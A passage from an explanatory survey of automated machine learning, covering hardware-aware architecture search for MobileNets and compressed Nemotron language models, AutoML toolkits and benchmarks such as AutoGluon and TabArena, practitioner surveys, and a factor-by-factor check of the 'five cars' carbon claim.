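After the search, people changed the network by hand in ways that the search space did not allow. They moved a slow layer near the end of the network to a point where the image has shrunk to a single position, which cut the running time by 7 ms. Halving the number of filters in the first layer cut another 2 ms. The finished MobileNetV3-Large had the same accuracy as MnasNet-A1, 75.2%, and took 51 ms instead of 71 ms on the same phone, so these two changes account for 9 ms of the 20 ms difference.

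People outside Google used MobileNetV3. *Efficient Deep Learning Architectures for Fast Identification of Bacterial Strains* (2021), for example, describes fine-tuning both sizes of the network to recognize bacteria on devices with limited resources.

MobileNetV3's speed turned out to depend on the kind of chip. Qin, Leichner and colleagues (2024), in *MobileNetV4*, report that it runs well on phone CPUs but not on graphics chips, signal processors or Google's EdgeTPU. They explain such differences with a simple estimate of a network's running time:

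$$\text{time}\approx\sum_i\max\left(\frac{\text{multiply-adds}_i}{\text{peak arithmetic speed}},\;\frac{\text{bytes}_i}{\text{memory speed}}\right)$$

Each layer takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its memory traffic. For example, a layer might have 100 million multiply-adds and 10 megabytes of data. A CPU that does 50 billion multiply-adds and moves 10 gigabytes per second needs 2 ms for the arithmetic and 1 ms for the data, so halving the arithmetic halves the layer's time. An accelerator with 100 times the arithmetic speed and twice the memory speed needs 0.02 ms for the arithmetic and 0.5 ms for the data, so halving the arithmetic saves nothing. A search that measures latency only on a CPU will favor designs that save arithmetic.

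For MobileNetV4, Qin and colleagues designed a flexible block by hand and used a weight-sharing search to choose among its four forms. Sharing weights biased the search towards small filters and narrow layers. They reduced this bias by choosing layer sizes first and block details second, which raised accuracy from 81.26% to 81.48% and made the network about 5% faster. Choosing among forms added little once the right form was available. A search limited to blocks like those in ConvNeXt reached 83.2%, compared with 83.3% for a search over all four forms at the same speed.

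The MobileNetV4 paper also reports results for older MobileNets retrained with modern methods, which is unusual. MobileNetV2 rose to 73.4% and MobileNetV3 to 75.5%. The gap between them shrank from 3.2 points to 2.1, so about a third of MobileNetV3's published lead had come from training. The smallest MobileNetV4 reached 73.8% and was about twice as fast as the retrained MobileNetV2 on a Pixel 6 CPU (2.4 ms against 5.0 ms). On a Pixel 8 EdgeTPU, both took 0.7 ms.

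Google's researchers made these measurements. Ross Wightman has since rebuilt MobileNetV4 for timm, a widely used collection of image models, and improved its training. MLPerf Mobile, an industry speed test for phones, also adopted one version of the model.

### Swish

An activation function is the simple curve that a network applies to each number between layers. The usual choice was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used automated search to look for a better one. The best they found, which *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) calls Swish, is

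$$f(x)=x\cdot\operatorname{sigmoid}(\beta x)$$

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so Swish looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. With $\beta=1$, an input of 2 gives 1.76 and an input of −1 gives −0.27. In the researchers' tests, replacing ReLU with Swish consistently improved networks that people had tuned for ReLU.

People had already proposed the same curve. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits Swish with $\beta=1$ to Stefan Elfwing and colleagues, who called it SiLU, and *Searching for MobileNetV3* also cites an earlier paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) describes Swish as an adjustable variant of SiLU. The search rediscovered a hand-designed function, and the tests that came with the search helped make the function popular.

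Howard's team found the sigmoid too slow on phones and replaced it with straight lines:

$$\text{h-swish}(x)=x\cdot\frac{\min(\max(x+3,0),6)}{6}$$

The h-swish activation function raised MobileNetV3-Large's accuracy by 0.7 points over ReLU and added about 1 ms to its running time. The team contributed a fast implementation of h-swish to TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. Without it, the network would have taken 6 ms longer.

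In 2020 Noam Shazeer put Swish into the Transformer's feed-forward layers. His SwiGLU layer computes two sets of numbers from its input, applies Swish to one and multiplies the result by the other, so that one set controls how much of the other passes through. Meta's Llama and many other open language models use SwiGLU. This is probably the most widespread use of a function found by automated search, but Shazeer got about equally good results when he replaced Swish with GELU, a hand-designed function. The multiplication, which people also designed, seems to matter more than the exact function.

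### Shrinking trained language models

Training thousands of large language models to compare their architectures is infeasible, so *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a trained model and searches for more efficient replacements for its parts. The team at NVIDIA applied this method to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. For each layer, they allowed six options for the attention part and nine for the feed-forward part. The options included keeping the part, shrinking it, replacing it with a single linear layer and removing it. That gives 54 combinations per layer and about $10^{138}$ possible models.

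Puzzle trains each replacement to imitate the part it replaces. Training the attention and feed-forward options separately requires at most $(6+9)\times80=1{,}200$ small training jobs, compared with 4,320 for all the combinations. It then measures how much time and memory each option needs on the target chip. To estimate the damage an option does, it puts that option alone into the original model and measures how far the output probabilities move. Finally, a solver picks one option $j_i$ for each layer $i$:

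$$\min\sum_i d_{i,j_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i t_{i,j_i}\le T$$

where $d$ is the damage, $t$ is the running time and $T$ is the limit. Memory has a similar limit. An example with two layers and a limit of 5 ms shows why the layers need to be considered together (the numbers are illustrative).

| Option | Time | Damage in layer 1 | Damage in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 ms | 0 | 0 |
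| Shrink | 2 ms | 2 | 6 |
| Replace with a linear layer | 1 ms | 3 | 9 |

Giving each layer half the time means shrinking both, which does 8 units of damage in total. Replacing layer 1 and keeping layer 2 uses the full 5 ms and does 3 units of damage. On the real model, a layer-by-layer method scored 70.7% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, while the solver's choice scored 78.4% at the same speed.

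Adding up the damages ignores how the replacements affect one another, so Puzzle ends by training the whole new model to imitate the original. The result, Nemotron-51B, kept 98.4% of Llama's average score on 11 benchmarks and produced 1.76 to 2.17 times as much text per GPU, depending on input and output length. The final training used 45 billion tokens, 0.3% of what Meta used for Llama.

Bercovich and colleagues also built a model of the same speed from randomly chosen replacement parts. After 10 billion tokens of training, it scored 66.0% on MMLU, compared with 79.7% for Nemotron-51B. The gap is large enough to show that the choice of parts mattered, although the baseline was a single random draw, as in the ENAS paper.

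NVIDIA has used the method repeatedly, and other companies have released models based on related ideas:

| Model | What the search chose | Hardware limit | Developers' reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-51B | the parts of each layer | one H100 GPU | up to 2.17 times the throughput, 98.4% of the accuracy |
| Llama-405B version behind Nemotron-Ultra-253B | the parts of each layer | eight H100s or one B100 | 1.5 times as fast, 99.5% of the accuracy |
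| Nemotron-H-47B | one layer design for the whole model | one RTX 5090, with a million tokens of context | 99.94% of the accuracy of the 56-billion-weight original |
| Jet-Nemotron, two billion weights | where to keep full attention | memory for earlier tokens | up to 53.6 times the generation speed |
| LFM2 | the mix of layer types | latency and memory on small devices | up to twice as fast on CPUs as models of similar size |

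The last row comes from the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) by Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops. The company measured the candidates in its search on the hardware and chose short convolutions with a few attention layers. It trained the models on 10 to 12 trillion tokens, so the search shaped a new family of models instead of shrinking an existing one.

In October 2026 NVIDIA released a model that fits into 24 GB of memory. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how a joint search and compression method cut the model's parent from 120 billion weights to 74 billion. At two bits per weight, the parent's weights alone would take 30 GB and the smaller model's take 18.5 GB. The method uses gradient descent to learn the architecture choices together with the weights, as DARTS does, and adds a penalty for missing the size target. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) attributes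 that family's throughput to a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers (which process text with a fixed-size memory) that uses only part of the weights for each token, so a Nemotron model's speed does not always come from search.

All the results in the table are the developers' own. Outsiders can test these models because the weights are public, but a good benchmark score would be weak evidence that the search helped, because Nemotron-51B got most of its ability from Llama and LFM2's rivals had different training data. To test the search properly, outsiders would have to shrink the same parent model with and without it, using the same amount of retraining.

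Fitted formulas are also an alternative to search. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) combines a prediction of a design's loss with a speed estimate like the one used for MobileNetV4. The paper claims that this cuts the time to choose an architecture from months to a few days.

### Designs that fell out of use

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Advances in neural architecture search*, credit NASNet with the idea of a searched cell that people can move from one dataset to another. The idea lasted longer than the networks did:

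- **NASNet and AmoebaNet.** They were slow for their accuracy. Qin and colleagues note that designs with many parallel paths can run inefficiently even when they need little arithmetic, because they access memory in complicated ways. Keras, a popular software library, included trained NASNet networks, so being available in a library did not guarantee lasting use.
- **Zoph and Le's recurrent cell.** A well-tuned LSTM matched it, and Transformers then replaced recurrent networks for most language tasks.
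- **The Evolved Transformer.** Its advantage mostly disappeared in another team's code.
- **AutoAugment's policies.** RandAugment did as well with almost no search, and Qin and colleagues used it in training MobileNetV4.

The standard Transformer also left less to search for. *Rethink the Future of AutoML* points out that its connections are largely fixed and that only a few sizes need tuning. The post also describes search and pruning (removing parts of a trained network) as closely related, and Puzzle combines the two.

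### Why speed searches spread

For both the phone networks and the compressed language models, developers could measure speed directly, knew which chip the model would run on, and searched near a design that already worked. MobileNetV3's poor speed on other chips, where its advantage shrank, suggests that knowing the chip mattered.

These conditions don't guarantee adoption. The Evolved Transformer search also had a measurable target, known hardware and a space built around a good design, but it improved results by only half a BLEU point, which a change of code or training can cancel. A search for speed can halve the number of chips a company needs. Swish spread without any hardware target because trying it takes one line of code, and Lion is just as easy to try.

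Ownership may also explain why some designs were adopted. Google developed MnasNet and also makes Pixel phones and TensorFlow Lite. NVIDIA sells the GPUs that Puzzle targets, and had to extend its own software to run layers of different shapes. Both companies had reasons to release these models even if a simpler method would have worked as well. Use by outsiders is better evidence of a design's value. SwiGLU has the strongest evidence of this kind, because Meta adopted it despite having no stake in the search, which Google ran.

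Companies also rarely publish failed searches. The developers of the leading closed models disclose little about how they choose their architectures, so it is unclear how much automated search shaped those models, if at all.

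## AutoML toolkits, competitions and user surveys

Many applied problems start with a table of data. A bank might have a row for each customer, columns for age, income and past payments, and a final column recording whether the customer repaid a loan. AutoML toolkits choose and train models on such a table, then predict the final column for new rows. The first widely known toolkit was Auto-WEKA, which added automatic model search to WEKA, a free package of learning algorithms.

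### Choosing the algorithm and its settings together

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, first ran WEKA's 39 classifiers with default settings on 21 datasets. On one dataset, the error rates ranged from 4.93% to 99.24%. No classifier did well on every dataset, so someone who always uses a favourite will sometimes get poor results. Tuning matters too, so they combined the two choices into one problem, combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization (CASH):

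$$A^*_{\lambda^*}\in\arg\min_{A^{(j)}\in\mathcal{A},\;\lambda\in\Lambda^{(j)}}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

Here $A^{(j)}$ is one of the algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of its allowed settings, and the sum averages the validation loss over $k$ cross-validation splits. Auto-WEKA treats the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter. If its value is "nearest neighbours", for example, the number of neighbours becomes active and the settings for decision trees don't apply. Including the options for selecting columns and combining classifiers, there are 786 hyperparameters. Auto-WEKA can search them with SMAC or TPE, because both handle such conditional settings.

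The main baseline was a random search over algorithms and settings, which used an average of 400 processor-hours per dataset, compared with 120 for Auto-WEKA. With SMAC, Auto-WEKA had a lower cross-validation error than random search on 20 of the 21 datasets. On test data, it did better on 14, tied on one and did worse on six. Those six all had fewer than 3,000 training rows. Overtuning would produce this pattern, since it is more likely with small datasets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the search strategy, because random search covered a smaller space.

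Auto-WEKA could only choose among the methods in WEKA. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 62.4%, while the convolutional network that Snoek and colleagues tuned in the same year had an error of 15%.

### Warm starts and evolved pipelines

auto-sklearn, from 2015, also uses Bayesian optimization. It searches over pipelines, which are sequences of preprocessing steps followed by a model. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022), in *AMLB*, describe two additions that distinguish it from Auto-WEKA.

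auto-sklearn gives its search a warm start. It describes a new dataset by 38 features, finds the 25 most similar among 208 earlier datasets, and first tries the pipelines that worked best on those. The STATLOG and METAL projects had used dataset features to recommend algorithms rather than to start a search. auto-sklearn's second version replaced the matching with a fixed list of pipelines that had done well across hundreds of datasets. This suggests that matching by features was not essential, although the new version also changed several other things.

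The second addition is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. A search trains many models and normally keeps only the best. auto-sklearn instead builds an ensemble from the trained models, repeatedly adding whichever one most improves the ensemble's average prediction on validation data. A model can be added more than once, which gives it more weight.

TPOT uses genetic programming to evolve pipelines, whose branches can preprocess the data in different ways. Selection favours accurate pipelines with few components, to reduce overfitting. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoGluon-Tabular* that many of the randomly assembled pipelines don't work at all, which wastes time.

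### Stacking in AutoGluon

Erickson's team at Amazon built AutoGluon, which outperformed the earlier toolkits in the team's tests without doing any hyperparameter search. Using preset hyperparameters, it trains six kinds of model, including neural networks, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees. It then combines them by stacking, in which further models learn from the first models' predictions.

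For example, suppose a phone company wants to predict which customers will cancel. Each of two models gives a probability, and the company predicts a cancellation if it is above 0.5. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Contract | Model A | Model B | Average | Did the customer cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | yes |
| Monthly | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | no |
| Yearly | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | yes |
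| Yearly | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | no |

Each model gets two customers right, and so does the average. No fixed weighting gets all four right, because predicting the first customer correctly requires a weight above 57% on model A, and predicting the last correctly requires one below 43%. But model A is right about the monthly contracts and model B about the yearly ones. If this pattern holds across thousands of customers, a decision tree that sees both predictions and the contract type can learn which prediction to use. AutoGluon therefore gives its second layer the original columns as well as the first layer's predictions.

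The second layer must be trained on predictions for rows that the first-layer models were not trained on. Otherwise, a model that had memorised its training rows would appear perfect, and the second layer would rely on it too much. AutoGluon avoids this with bagging. As in cross-validation, it trains several copies of each model, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and uses each copy to predict the part left out. With five parts, six kinds of model and two layers, this requires 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 training runs. Finally, AutoGluon weights the second layer's predictions using auto-sklearn's ensemble method.

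To see what each part contributes, Erickson and colleagues removed features one after another and tested each version on 39 datasets. On each dataset, they rescaled the losses so that the best version scored 0 and the worst scored 1.

| Version | Average rescaled loss |
|---|---|
| Full AutoGluon | 0.17 |
| Without repeating the bagging on new splits | 0.22 |
| Also without multi-layer stacking | 0.52 |
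| Also without bagging | 0.72 |
| Also without the neural network | 0.82 |

Removing stacking caused the largest increase. The test did not include a version with hyperparameter search, so it can't show whether search would also have helped. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) provides some evidence that it might. The paper's toolkit, which searches for neural networks and their settings, did better than AutoGluon when neither combined models, but with stacking, AutoGluon had a small lead.

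Applied researchers still use AutoGluon. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026), for example, applies it to maintenance data from Scania trucks.

### Cloud services

Google began offering Cloud AutoML in 2018, starting with image classification. Customers uploaded labelled examples and got a trained model that ran on Google's computers. Microsoft added automated model selection to its Azure Machine Learning service the same year, and Amazon launched SageMaker Autopilot in 2019.

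Erickson and colleagues at Amazon compared their own toolkit, AutoGluon, with a competing product, Google's AutoML service for tabular data. Google had not fully disclosed how its service worked. The service trained on at least 92 machines at $19.32 an hour, while AutoGluon used one. On 11 past Kaggle competitions, Google's service beat AutoGluon on three, lost on seven and failed on one.

The cloud products later became parts of larger platforms. Google moved its AutoML services into Vertex AI in 2021. In 2024 it ended AutoML training for text classification and directed customers to its Gemini language models. In 2023 Amazon moved Autopilot into SageMaker Canvas, a tool for people who don't write code. Microsoft kept its version as a feature of Azure Machine Learning.

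### The ChaLearn challenges and the AutoML Benchmark

In the AutoML challenges that the organization ChaLearn ran between 2015 and 2018, participants submitted programs that had to build models for hidden datasets without human help. Versions of auto-sklearn customized for the challenges won two of them. According to Gijsbers and colleagues, most of the submitted programs failed on at least some datasets, for example by running out of memory.

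Gijsbers and colleagues built the AutoML Benchmark, a standard test for free toolkits. An updated edition, mostly using software versions from June 2023, covers nine toolkits and 104 datasets. Each toolkit gets eight processor cores, 32 GB of memory and either one or four hours, and the toolkit's developers choose its preset. If a toolkit crashes or runs far over time, it gets the score of a program that makes the same prediction for every row, because leaving failures out would favour toolkits that fail on the hardest datasets.

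The strongest baseline is a random forest with one tuned hyperparameter, the number of columns each split may consider. Tuning tries up to 11 values, much as a person might in a first attempt. For yes-or-no tasks, the benchmark measures AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gets 0.5. The table shows six of the yes-or-no tasks with a one-hour limit.

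| Task | AutoGluon | Tuned random forest |
|---|---|---|
| airlines | 0.732 | 0.661 |
| Amazon_employee_access | 0.902 | 0.863 |
| adult | 0.932 | 0.910 |
| churn | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| credit-g | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| sf-police-incidents | 0.697 | 0.703 |

Across all 41 yes-or-no tasks, AutoGluon's median lead was 0.01 (calculated from the published scores), and the forest did better on five. A lead of 0.01 means ranking one more pair in 100 correctly, which may matter a lot to a bank with millions of customers but very little to someone with a small dataset.

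AutoGluon had the best average rank in almost every setting, but its lead over the runner-up was usually not statistically significant. Only AutoGluon and LightAutoML, a toolkit designed for financial services, ranked significantly above the baselines in every setting. TPOT usually ranked last among the toolkits and did about as well as the tuned random forest.

Four hours of training gave only slightly better results than one hour did. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that the search spaces limited the other toolkits. If the best result requires stacking and a toolkit can't stack, more time won't help. AutoGluon's most accurate preset made predictions extremely slowly, because each new row has to pass through many models.

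The toolkits differ in their models, preprocessing and search methods, so their rankings can't show which of these made the difference. The researchers left auto-sklearn's second version out of the rankings because its meta-learning had used many of the benchmark's datasets. A system that has learned from a benchmark's data can look better than it is, even if nobody intended this.

### TabArena and the value of tuning

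Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, launched a benchmark with a public leaderboard that they planned to keep updating. They tested most models with their default settings and 200 random configurations on 51 datasets, and trained about 25 million models in total. They rated the results with Elo scores, as in chess, and set a default random forest to 1,000. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to winning on a share of datasets equal to

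$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |
| TabM (neural network) | 1,348 | 1,455 | 1,552 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 |

The last column combines several configurations of the same model. For RealMLP, this added twice as many points as choosing the single best configuration. The value of tuning also depended on the defaults. Tuned LightGBM led its default version by 244 points, which corresponds to winning about 80% of the time. For CatBoost, whose developers had chosen better defaults, the lead was 43 points, or about 56%, and tuning took about 240 times as long as one default run. Developers can therefore do much of the tuning once, when they set a package's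 defaults, so that later users don't each have to repeat it.

TabPFN's second version did best by a large margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it. With tuning and ensembling, it also beat AutoGluon, which had four hours per dataset. The TabArena team included developers of AutoGluon, TabPFN and RealMLP, but it published its code and results. The ranking is from TabArena's launch in 2025, before three later versions of TabPFN, so it doesn't show which model is best now. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for state-of-the-art claims, analyses TabArena's 30 two-class, eight multi-class and 13 regression tasks separately because a single rating can hide differences between them.

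### Toolkits against people on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions allow a rough comparison between AutoML toolkits and human experts. In its best cases, AutoGluon's predictions after four hours of training would have placed 42nd of 3,505 teams in one past competition and 39th of 2,920 in another. After 24 hours, it would have placed 23rd in the first. In the seven competitions where all six toolkits tested ran successfully, AutoGluon beat an average of 70% of teams.

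Beating most Kaggle teams is also easier than it sounds. Gijsbers and colleagues note that many entries are test runs, and that a significant share don't beat a simple baseline. They also cite a study by Marc-André Zöller and Marco Huber in which people still found better solutions than the toolkits.

In 2019 Google entered its AutoML system in a one-day contest at KaggleDays in San Francisco and reported that it came second out of 74 teams. That is a strong result against people who had little time, but it was a single contest, and most Kaggle competitions last for months.

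### The work that stays with people

Kaggle and the benchmarks start from a finished table with a chosen target, and someone has to produce that table. TabArena examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51. It rejected others because they were duplicates, had quality or licence problems, or didn't represent a real prediction task. It also excluded data in which the rows depend on one another, such as repeated measurements over time. It didn't construct new columns from existing ones, although doing so could have changed its ranking of models.

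For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Doris Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had used AutoML in real applications. All of them mixed manual and automated work. They gave the tools hints, reshaped data into a form the tools could read and put safeguards around the output. Xin and colleagues concluded that complete automation was neither realistic nor desirable.

*How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) reports that respondents' work was much less automated than they would prefer. The paper still argues for keeping people involved, with the amount of automation depending on the person, the task and the stage of work.

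Estimates of how many people use AutoML depend on what counts as use. Gijsbers and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Koen van der Blom and colleagues, in which 69% of 307 practitioners used automated model selection and tuning at least partly. *Fits and Starts* (2021), an interview study of AutoML in companies, counted people as active users if they or anyone on their team used a tool, however rarely.

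Recruitment also affects the answers. All 19 people interviewed for *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) had used AutoML at work, and the survey in *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (2023) also sought engineers with real experience of it. Such samples can show how people use the tools, but they leave out people who never found a reason to try them.

Machine-learning researchers themselves seem to have made little use of the more advanced methods. Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux surveyed researchers who had papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, about how they ran their experiments. Most of those who tuned hyperparameters did so by hand or with simple methods such as grid search, and few used Bayesian optimization. One possible reason is that researchers who tune by hand also learn how a new model behaves, which helps them find mistakes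 and decide what to try next.

These surveys and interviews all date from 2023 or earlier. Language-model agents can now write code to clean data and check results, so practitioners may have given them some of the work that the older toolkits didn't automate.

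## Public claims of 2017–2020 checked against later records

Most people heard about automated machine learning from companies, analysts and the press. Two claims spread especially widely between 2017 and 2020. One was that software would soon take over the work of machine-learning experts, and the other was that training one AI model emitted as much carbon as five cars.

### What the speakers said about replacing experts

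Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AutoML at the company's developer conference on 17 May 2017. In his post for the event, *Making AI work for everyone*, he hoped that within three to five years it would be possible for "hundreds of thousands of developers to design new neural nets for their particular needs". That puts the deadline between May 2020 and May 2022. His words on stage, as Analytics India Magazine reported them, were weaker. He wanted huge numbers of developers to be able to *use* machine learning, which doesn't require designing a network.

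In March 2018 Jeff Dean, a leader of Google's AI research, suggested that 100 times as much computation might one day replace machine-learning expertise, giving architecture search as his only example. Google had launched Cloud AutoML two months earlier. 9to5Google's *Google’s Cloud AutoML service handles all the heavy work* described it as a product for businesses and developers without such expertise. Before the launch, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, said that AI had to reach more people. The press text containing her comments, reposted on the blog pbokelly (2018), also called the technology "limited for now".

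The best-known forecast came from the research firm Gartner, which predicted in January 2017 that software would automate more than 40% of data-science tasks by 2020 (Gartner, 2017). It also predicted that by 2019 "citizen data scientists", people who build models but whose main job is something else, would produce a larger amount of advanced analysis than data scientists. Gartner expected fewer data scientists to be able to do the same amount of work, but said every advanced project would still need one or two.

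Some headlines went further. Gartner's announcement was about tasks, but a telecoms news site ran the story that day as *AI set to replace data scientist jobs now too* (2017). The article itself said only that data scientists would spend more time on important work. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) was more careful, describing AI software that can "help make" AI software. By December 2017, after NASNet's results on ImageNet, headlines said that Google's AI had built an AI better than any made by people.

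### How the claims turned out

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks can design neural networks (Pichai) | already true in 2017 | true, within search spaces that people designed |
| Huge numbers of developers can use machine learning (Pichai, on stage) | none | true by 2019 |
| Hundreds of thousands of developers can design new networks (Pichai, in writing) | May 2020 to May 2022 | no good evidence that it happened |
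| 100 times the computation can replace expertise (Dean) | none | too vague to score |
| Software automates over 40% of data-science tasks (Gartner) | 2020 | too vague to score |
| Citizen data scientists produce more advanced analysis than data scientists (Gartner) | 2019 | no agreed way to measure it |
| Google's AI built a better AI than any made by people (headlines) | already true in 2017 | overstated, since the hand-designed SENet was as accurate |

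Pichai's weaker claim came true largely without architecture search. The teaching organization fast.ai had much the same aim as Google. In *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML*, a talk at an AutoML workshop, its co-founder Rachel Thomas (2019) said it had helped over 200,000 non-experts use machine learning without using any methods from the AutoML literature. The count is fast.ai's own, but it would satisfy the claim even if overstated by half.

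Transfer learning, which adapts a pretrained network to a new task, was one of fast.ai's main tools, and Cloud AutoML used it too. Fast Forward Labs (2018), a research company, noted that Google credited both architecture search and transfer learning on its product page. The two techniques are based on nearly opposite assumptions. Transfer learning makes sense if one good network will serve many similar problems, while a separate search for each customer makes sense only if each dataset needs its own architecture. A customer who adapted an existing network got a custom model but had not designed a new network, so even a full count of Cloud AutoML's customers would not show whether Pichai's written claim was true.

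Dean's suggestion that computation could replace expertise is harder to judge. Computation did replace some expertise, but mostly through pretraining. A company uses a huge amount of computation to train one model, and millions of people then use that model for tasks that once needed a specialist. In Dean's example, extra computation instead finds a new architecture for each problem. Skeptics also pointed out that Google sells computing time and so had a commercial interest in the idea.

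It is unclear what Gartner's 40% measures, because the announcement included no list of tasks, no starting level and no method of counting. If a data scientist has ten kinds of task and software takes over four that fill only a tenth of her week, it has automated 40% of her tasks but 10% of her work. RTInsights' *Are Data Science Tasks Destined for Automation* asked at the time whether Gartner's analysts had spoken with data scientists. Gartner listed the forecast for clients as a "strategic planning assumption". The word "AutoML" was also unclear. Fast Forward Labs (2017) found at least three meanings in use: letting anyone do data science, making experts faster, and automating the design of architectures and optimizers. A forecast about one of these can fail even if a forecast about another succeeds.

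Official employment figures are evidence against the headline about jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were about 113,000 data scientists in 2021 and 246,000 in 2024. But the bureau did not report data scientists as a separate occupation until 2021, so the series can't show what happened between Gartner's forecast and its deadline. Some of the growth may also come from employers renaming analyst jobs. The figures also don't contradict Gartner's forecast, because if automation lets each data scientist do more, companies may want more analysis and hire more people to do it.

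### Clune's case for automating everything

In 2019 Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn to produce general AI so that people would not have to build it piece by piece. He called for automating the design of architectures, learning algorithms, and the environments in which systems learn.

Clune's main evidence was a trend in image recognition, where networks that learned their own features had outperformed features that researchers spent years designing by hand. He expected the same to happen to the other parts of AI systems that people still design. He also thought the manual route was harder than it looks, because researchers would have to find every necessary building block and then work out how to combine them all. Darwinian evolution provides an existence proof, since it produced human intelligence without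 a designer.

Evolution also had a planet and billions of years, so the existence proof doesn't show that the approach is practical. Clune accepted that it would take enormous computation but argued that people could make the process far more efficient than nature's. He set no date and said that either route might succeed first, so later records can't show that he was wrong. The record since 2019 is mixed. AutoML-Zero and DeepMind's discovered reinforcement-learning rule show some progress on learning algorithms, but people designed the architecture behind today's language models.

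### How one search became five cars

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from training several language-processing models. They measured the power the hardware drew and multiplied it by training times from the original papers to get energy use. They then multiplied by 1.58, an average that covers data-centre overhead, mainly cooling, and by 0.954 pounds of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, the US average for electricity.

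One of their examples was the search that found the Evolved Transformer. It had run for 979 million training steps. A large standard Transformer takes 84 hours to do 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs, so they calculated that the search would take 274,120 hours on such a machine, which draws about 1.515 kilowatts:

$$274{,}120 \times 1.515 \times 1.58 \times 0.954 \approx 626{,}000 \text{ pounds}$$

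The estimate equals 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost exactly five times the 126,000 pounds that the paper's table lists for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. The estimate for training the large Transformer once was 192 pounds.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the press picked up the table after one of the researchers tweeted it. The article in MIT Technology Review (2019) explained that the figure came from architecture search, and that the highest-emitting model without it, BERT, produced about 1,400 pounds. But the headline, preserved in the Journal of Petroleum Technology's reprint, *Training a Single Artificial-Intelligence Model Can Emit as Much Carbon*, was about training a single model. For BERT, the headline's figure is more than 400 times too high.

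Later articles dropped the qualification. In December 2020 The Conversation applied the five-car comparison to "training an AI model", and ITPro's *Why cutting-edge innovation is killing the planet* applied it to a single large language model. When Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025, nine still repeated the claim.

### The correction, factor by factor

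*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the figure as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The paper came from a group at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, that included all three developers of the Evolved Transformer. The table breaks the difference into five factors, recalculated here from the two papers' figures.

| | Strubell's estimate | The actual search | Reduction |
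|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each candidate | large Transformer, 0.28 hours per 1,000 steps | base Transformer, 0.12 hours | 2.33 times |
| Data per step | 32,768 tokens, on eight chips | 4,096 tokens, on one chip | 8 times |
| Type of chip | P100, 117,480 hours at 189 watts | TPU v2, 32,633 hours at 208 watts | 3.28 times |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.44 times |
| CO₂ per kilowatt-hour | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg | 1.00 times |

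The factors in the last column multiply to 88. The first two, whose product is 18.7, correct a mistake. The search saved computation by training small candidate models with little data per step, but Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size ones. Correcting only this mistake lowers the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2, about a quarter of a car's lifetime emissions.

Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, and 15.2 tonnes is a better estimate of that. The 3.2-tonne figure is for Google's own chips and data centre. Cleaner electricity did not contribute to the lower figure, because the search ran in Georgia, where Google's power was about as carbon-intensive as the national average.

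Not all the errors inflated the original estimate. Patterson and colleagues measured 271 to 296 watts per chip in P100 systems training similar models, well above the 189 in the original estimate, so the true figure for ordinary GPUs is probably somewhat higher than 15.2 tonnes. Their total also leaves out the emissions from making the chips and from any searches before the main one. Outsiders can't check all of it, because it depends on Google's measurements.

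### The reply

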